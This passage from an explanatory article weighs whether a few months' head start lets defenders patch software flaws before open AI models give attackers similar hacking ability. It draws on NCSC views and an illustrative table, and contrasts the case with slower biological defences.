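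### Whom the delay protects

If defenders get a capability first, they can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a free version. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, Epoch AI reports. Whether four to seven months is long enough depends on the system. If finding and fixing a flaw takes f months, installing the fix takes i months and attackers get the capability after L months, the owner is safe in time if

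f + i < L.

The times in this table are made up, with L set at five months.

| System | Find and fix | Install | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Web browser that updates itself | 2 months | 1 week | Safe with almost three months to spare |
| Company server that staff update by hand | 2 months | 4 months | Exposed for one month |
| Hospital scanner that needs safety approval | 4 months | 12 months | Exposed for 11 months |
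| Machine whose maker no longer supports it | Never | Never | Exposed until the owner replaces it |

Software makers have used the time well. The Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The weak point is getting fixes installed. The NCSC finds that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a fix already exists. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds that some old equipment can't receive updates.

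The formula understates the risk to people who are slow to install updates, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. After PHP, a widely used web programming language, received two fixes on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, though most didn't work. Attackers may not need a frontier model to turn a fix into an attack. Microsoft had fixed the flaw used in the WannaCry attack two months earlier, so most victims either hadn't installed the update or were using systems too old to get it automatically.

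The delay therefore mainly protects large software companies, organisations that update automatically and anyone given early access by an American developer. It does much less for small firms, local hospitals and poorer countries. Chinese defenders may benefit least from American models, because the US government has restricted foreign access to some of them. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations like these to inspect their own software, which is a real benefit for anyone without access to a closed model.

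Defenders also can't automate as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites Dave Chismon of the NCSC, who points out that an attack either works or doesn't, while a defensive measure has no clear sign of success and can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to check each defensive step. The NCSC still expects defenders to keep the advantage in the long run, because they own the networks and can change them, but only if they invest. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents.

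The AI Security Institute expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Anyone who can rent the chips would then have something like GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability. That would put networks with no known weaknesses at risk, as well as the neglected ones that attackers break into now.

In biology a few months would achieve much less, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines were approved in Britain and the United States about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and billions of people waited longer. Governments can't make a vaccine in advance for a pathogen they haven't seen. They can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, stockpile good masks, improve ventilation and watch for unusual outbreaks. These measures would help against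 natural pandemics too, but most take years, so governments would have to start well before a trial showed that a free model could guide a beginner through the work.
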